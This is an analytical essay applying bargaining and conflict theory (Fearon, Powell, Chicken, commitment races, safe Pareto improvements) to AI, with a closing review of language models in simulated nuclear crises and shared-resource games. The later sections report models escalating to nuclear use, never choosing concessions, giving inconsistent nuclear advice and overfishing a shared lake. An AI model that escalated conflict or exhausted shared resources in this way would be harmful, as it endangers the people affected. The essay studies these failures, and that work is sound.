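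Three rivals have agreed publicly, whereas Critch's boards only wish privately that the others would stop. But Anthropic and OpenAI promised only what each could do alone. Evaluators could still make a later bargain easier by confirming that every company was keeping to it, if the companies let them share their findings. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. One such company can matter a great deal, because in the two-developer game a single fast developer leaves only a 61% chance of surviving 50 rounds.

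On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord shows that the main American companies, including Meta, which had doubted the need to slow down, can sign a common text. However, these terms concern how each company governs itself and set no limit on how fast it develops AI. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that expected to gain by breaking it would lose little except its reputation.

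Shulman's argument relied on governments, whose response so far has been mixed. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, even though leading executives were urging caution. This is an imperfect test of the argument, because Shulman imagined superhuman advisers with no interests of their own, and executives who sell AI are less credible. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure limits AI development, but the channel could give both governments early evidence of the smaller accidents that might persuade them to limit it.

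## Whether game theory explains and prevents conflict between powerful agents

In *The Dark Side of the Force* (1994), the economist Jack Hirshleifer complained that his profession had studied production and trade at length but largely neglected conflict. He thought economists relied too much on Coase's idea that people never pass up a mutually beneficial exchange. He paired it with a principle he named after Machiavelli, that nobody passes up a chance to gain at someone else's expense, and thought each was only part of the truth.

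Hirshleifer and others developed models in which people can invest in force as well as in production. Suppose that two countries have 100 units of resources each. They divide these between production and arms, and each then gets a share of their combined output equal to its share of their combined arms. If both kept equally small forces, each would end up with almost 100. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50. A country that cut its arms to 40 would produce more but get only 44% of a combined output of 110, or about 49. The two countries waste half their wealth without fighting, and the price of anarchy is 2.

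This model explains why rivals arm. It doesn't explain why they would fight instead of dividing the output peacefully according to their strength.

### Why a costly war needs an explanation

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops states from reaching a settlement that both would prefer to war. Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 100, that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that war would cost each of them 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore be better off with any split that gives A more than 50 but less than 70. The width of this range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war.

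Fearon argues that any war that causes losses is inefficient in hindsight, because the two sides could have agreed to the same final division without fighting. He was replying to the many scholars who thought a war was easy to explain if the leaders on both sides expected to gain from it. They regarded such wars as Pareto efficient, because no settlement would have satisfied both sides. An explanation has to identify what prevented a settlement, not just show that one side expected to gain from war or that no world government existed to stop it.

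Fearon sets aside leaders who behave irrationally and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear the costs, although he considers the second group very important in practice. If A's leader would gain prestige worth 15 from a war instead of losing 10, the leader would demand at least 75. B would offer no more than 70, so no bargain would be possible. An AI system that negotiates for a state but doesn't share the state's losses could remove the bargaining range in the same way.

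For states that act as single rational decision-makers, Fearon finds two convincing explanations: hidden information and the inability to make binding promises.

### Hidden strength

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has a secret weapon that would raise its probability of winning to 80%. With the weapon, A would reject any offer below 70. B can offer 70, which A will accept in either case, and keep 30. Or B can offer 50, which A will accept only if it doesn't have the weapon. The lower offer is worth

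0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 38

to B, so B makes it and accepts a 30% risk of war. A can't prevent the war just by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would make the same announcement without the weapon in order to gain an extra 20. Demonstrating the weapon might convince B but could also help B to defend against it.

Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that the outbreak of war is partly random. In the example, B makes the same offer whether or not A has the weapon, and an observer who knows only what B knows can't tell whether war will follow. Gartzke compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon's theory may therefore be useful for reducing the risk of war but poor at predicting particular wars.

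*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) identifies other weaknesses in explanations based on hidden information. These explanations don't fit long wars well, because fighters usually learn a lot about each other in the first few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. The standard models also imply that a state that knew exactly what its rival would accept would always rather concede it than fight. But Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler in 1939 as it became surer of what he wanted.

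### Promises that a stronger state would break

Powell concludes that many wars result from an inability to commit. His argument applies when power is about to shift. For example, suppose a prize of 100 arises in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps every prize from then on. Side A has an 80% chance of winning now but will have only a 20% chance in the next period. Each side loses 10 if they fight.

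1. If A fights now, it has an 80% chance of taking both prizes. Its expected payoff is 160 − 10 = 150.
2. If A agrees to peace, B can give it the whole of the first prize, worth 100.
3. In the next period, B could fight with an 80% chance of winning, which would be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to it. B will therefore keep at least 70 of the second prize and leave A at most 30.
4. A can count on no more than 130 from peace, so it fights.

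Peace would be worth 200 in total to the two states, and war 180. B expects only 30 from an immediate war, so it would be willing to promise A 160 to avoid one. But to keep that promise, B would have to give A 60 in the second period and keep 40, when it could get 70 by fighting. Both states know this in advance, so A cannot rely on the promise. Neither state has made a mistake or hidden anything, and the price of anarchy is only 1.11 (200/180).

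The problem arises because the change in power is large compared with the cost of war. A would be willing to wait if its chance of winning fell no lower than 40%, or if war cost each side at least 20. B could also prevent the war by immediately giving A other assets worth at least 20, because A wouldn't have to rely on a promise.

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI is in A's position. Both countries therefore have a reason to slow the shift in power or share the technology that causes it. According to the folk theorem, repeated play can support cooperation, but it helps less when a war could eliminate one of the players.

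Powell finds the same mechanism when there is an advantage in attacking first. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, each loses 10 by fighting, and whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. An even split gives each side 50. If war broke out and each side were equally likely to strike first, each would expect 40, so both prefer the split. But a side that launches a surprise attack can expect 60, and neither can prove that it won't launch one. AI that could quickly disable a rival's weapons or data centres would create this kind of incentive to attack first.

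Some disputes concern things that are hard to divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought this could explain war in principle but found it less convincing than his other explanations. Clifton, drawing on Powell, describes how two countries could use a simulator they both trust. If A won 60% of simulated wars, they could hold a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the prize. A would then expect 60 instead of the 50 it would expect from war, and B would expect 40 instead of 30. However, if A lost the lottery, it would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect 50 by going to war. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as another commitment problem.

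He also describes a reason for war that most models omit. If deterring an attack costs a state 3 a year indefinitely, a war that costs 10 and removes the threat for good may seem worth fighting. The countries that spend half their resources on arms have an especially strong reason to think this way.

### Chicken when the stakes rise

In the example of shifting power, war stopped being worthwhile once it reduced each side's payoff by 20. This suggests a hopeful argument that conflict involving powerful AI will become too destructive for anyone to choose. The game of Chicken shows that this argument depends heavily on the players acting carefully.

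Two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses L, which is 10 in Clifton's version. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and a third in which both choose at random.

To find the random equilibrium, let q be the probability that the other driver drives on. Swerving is worth −q and driving on is worth (1 − q) − qL. A driver is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which requires q = 1/L. The chance of a crash is 1/L², so each driver's expected loss from crashes is L × 1/L² = 1/L. A worse crash therefore reduces the expected loss, because both drivers swerve so much more often.

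This no longer works if the drivers make mistakes. Suppose each drives on at least 1% of the time, perhaps because of a faulty sensor or misread signal, and their mistakes are independent.

| Cost of a crash to each driver | Chance that each drives on in the random equilibrium | Expected crash loss with perfect play | Minimum expected loss if each drives on at least 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
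| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 100 |

With a crash cost of 1,000, perfect players expect to lose 0.001 each, but players with a 1% error rate expect to lose at least 0.1. As the crash cost rises further, this minimum expected loss grows in proportion. If copies of one AI model control both cars and always err together, the chance of a crash is 1% instead of 0.01%, and the expected loss is 10. The earlier story of leaders who delegate military decisions to an unskilled machine is an example of this kind of error.

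Even perfect players consider only their own losses. If each driver loses 10 in a crash and bystanders lose 1,000, the drivers still crash 1% of the time, so the bystanders lose 10 on average. Higher stakes make conflict less likely only when the people choosing the risk would bear the losses themselves.

### How AI could change threats and promises

Clifton argues that AI may change bargaining between powerful actors because AI systems may be better at making credible commitments, able to modify themselves or build successors, and able to model one another more accurately. He also expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow, perhaps enormously, as the parties become more powerful.

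Some of these changes would help. If B could build a system that was certain to hand over 60 in the second period, A would accept the deal for 160 and the war over shifting power wouldn't happen. If A could let B inspect its weapons through a trusted program that revealed only A's chance of winning, B wouldn't need to gamble on a low offer.

But the same abilities make threats more credible. A driver in Chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it as early as possible. Clifton calls this a commitment race. The danger remains because two drivers who must decide at the same time whether to throw out the wheel are again playing Chicken. A machine that could rewrite its own goals might go further than any human leader by making itself want to carry out a threat.

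Transparency also has mixed effects. A country that monitors its rival closely can discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes building it. But a commitment is useful only if others can see it, so a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel when the other driver can't see it happen. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger. He thinks a world with one dominant power would at first sight have less conflict, but notes that scholars of international relations disagree about which distribution of power is safest.

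Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as in price-fixing. Their examples of conflict are social dilemmas, military uses of AI, and coercion or extortion. To address commitment problems, they suggest research both on letting agents simulate and inspect one another and on limiting agents' power to commit. Pursuing both seems right, since the ability to make binding commitments can make ultimatums irrevocable as well as peace treaties reliable.

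Version B of the two-developer game isn't a conflict by this definition, since both developers would rather both move fast than both be cautious. A programme that prevented conflict would therefore leave Version B's risk of ruin in place, unless someone also represented the people outside the game.

### Making conflict less harmful

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another approach, called a safe Pareto improvement, for people (the "principals") who delegate a negotiation to AI agents. It is a change to the agents' instructions or options that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however likely the agents were to end up in conflict. The principals don't have to agree on what a fair bargain would be or which equilibrium the agents will reach.

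Suppose two owners send AI agents to play Chicken with a crash cost of 10. The owners agree that if both agents drive on, each owner will pay a fine of 2 instead of suffering a real crash. They also tell the agents to bargain exactly as they would if the crash were real.

| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One drives on | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
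| Both drive on | −10 and −10 | −2 and −2 |

Neither owner can lose from the change, and both gain whenever the agents would have crashed. In the random equilibrium, each owner's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.02.

The guarantee depends on the agents following the instruction. If they respond to the real penalty of 2, each will drive on half the time and each owner's expected payoff will fall to −0.5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that agents play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. An owner might be tempted to break this assumption by secretly telling its agent to be more aggressive now that the penalty for a clash is smaller, so both owners need a way to check the instructions.

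Clifton discusses a related defense against extortion called a surrogate goal. Designers give an AI system a harmless goal, such as keeping a worthless token intact, and give it as much weight as the things the system's owner values. An extortionist would then threaten the token, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This defense fails against an attacker who wants to do real damage for its own sake.

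A safe Pareto improvement protects only the principals, and only relative to what their agents would otherwise have done. If the owners replaced a crash with a contest that left bystanders worse off by 50, the change would still qualify. In one round of version B, a switch from joint speed to joint caution doesn't qualify unless somebody compensates the developers. The method is promising for bargaining failures that both sides regret, but it doesn't rule out catastrophe.

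### Language models in simulated crises

Clifton warns that theories of rational bargaining may not describe real AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

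At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits the theory that the prospect of future rounds restrains players. But Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

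Payne also reports that the models showed the logic of preventive war in every game about a shift in power between the two states. This supports Powell less than it seems to, because the scenario included a line saying that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that line as a reason to attack. The rules may also help explain the absence of concessions. Every game had a winner, and if a model's only goal is to win, no bargain would suit both sides. Fearon's puzzle arises only when both sides lose something by fighting.

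A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the random accidents in Payne's game. An action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The criticism is fair about those two wars, which leaves the study with only one deliberate choice of all-out war.

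The post adds that even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes in at most 11% of its actions, and describes this as much less alarming than the headline figure of 95%. But both figures matter, because the games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with an 11% chance of a nuclear strike in each turn would have about an 84% chance of launching at least one in that time.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers,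 depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions, with no opponent, no earlier moves to respond to and no game to win. A model that seems restrained when asked for a single recommendation may not stay restrained over a long contest.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Some randomness is rational in a game like Chicken, but nothing suggests that the models were randomising deliberately. High stakes are reassuring when players are near-perfect, and an adviser that changes its recommendation on nuclear threats when asked again is far from that.

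The fixed options may have made the models look less cooperative than they are. In a check on a small sample, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Repeated-game theory also recommends conditional cooperation, which the main test didn't allow.

Critics doubt that such games reveal much about real crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data on language models, not on the human judgement that wargames exist to study. They suggest that models escalate partly because the classic texts on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank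 RUSI, likewise finds that Payne's simulations offer limited insight into real escalation.

Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experiments are therefore most relevant to the quality of the advice chatbots give. For advice, the inconsistency in the benchmark is more worrying than the nuclear strikes in Payne's games, because it doesn't depend on an invented world or a contest with a winner.

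### Language models that share a resource

Conflict can also destroy something valuable without threats or weapons. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave groups of five language-model agents a shared resource, such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. The agents caught fish each month and then discussed what to do. The remaining stock doubled every month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, but collapsed if it fell below 5 tons.

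If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100, and the group catches 600 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the group catches 100 tons and the lake is permanently empty. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents overfished more when they couldn't talk to one another. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

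Those models are old, and newer ones may manage a lake much better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to larger groups and includes a resource that one greedy round can destroy. In both studies, the agents face the same rules and share the consequences. Outside the laboratory, an agent's owner who gains from a larger catch can leave out the prompt that made the agents more careful.
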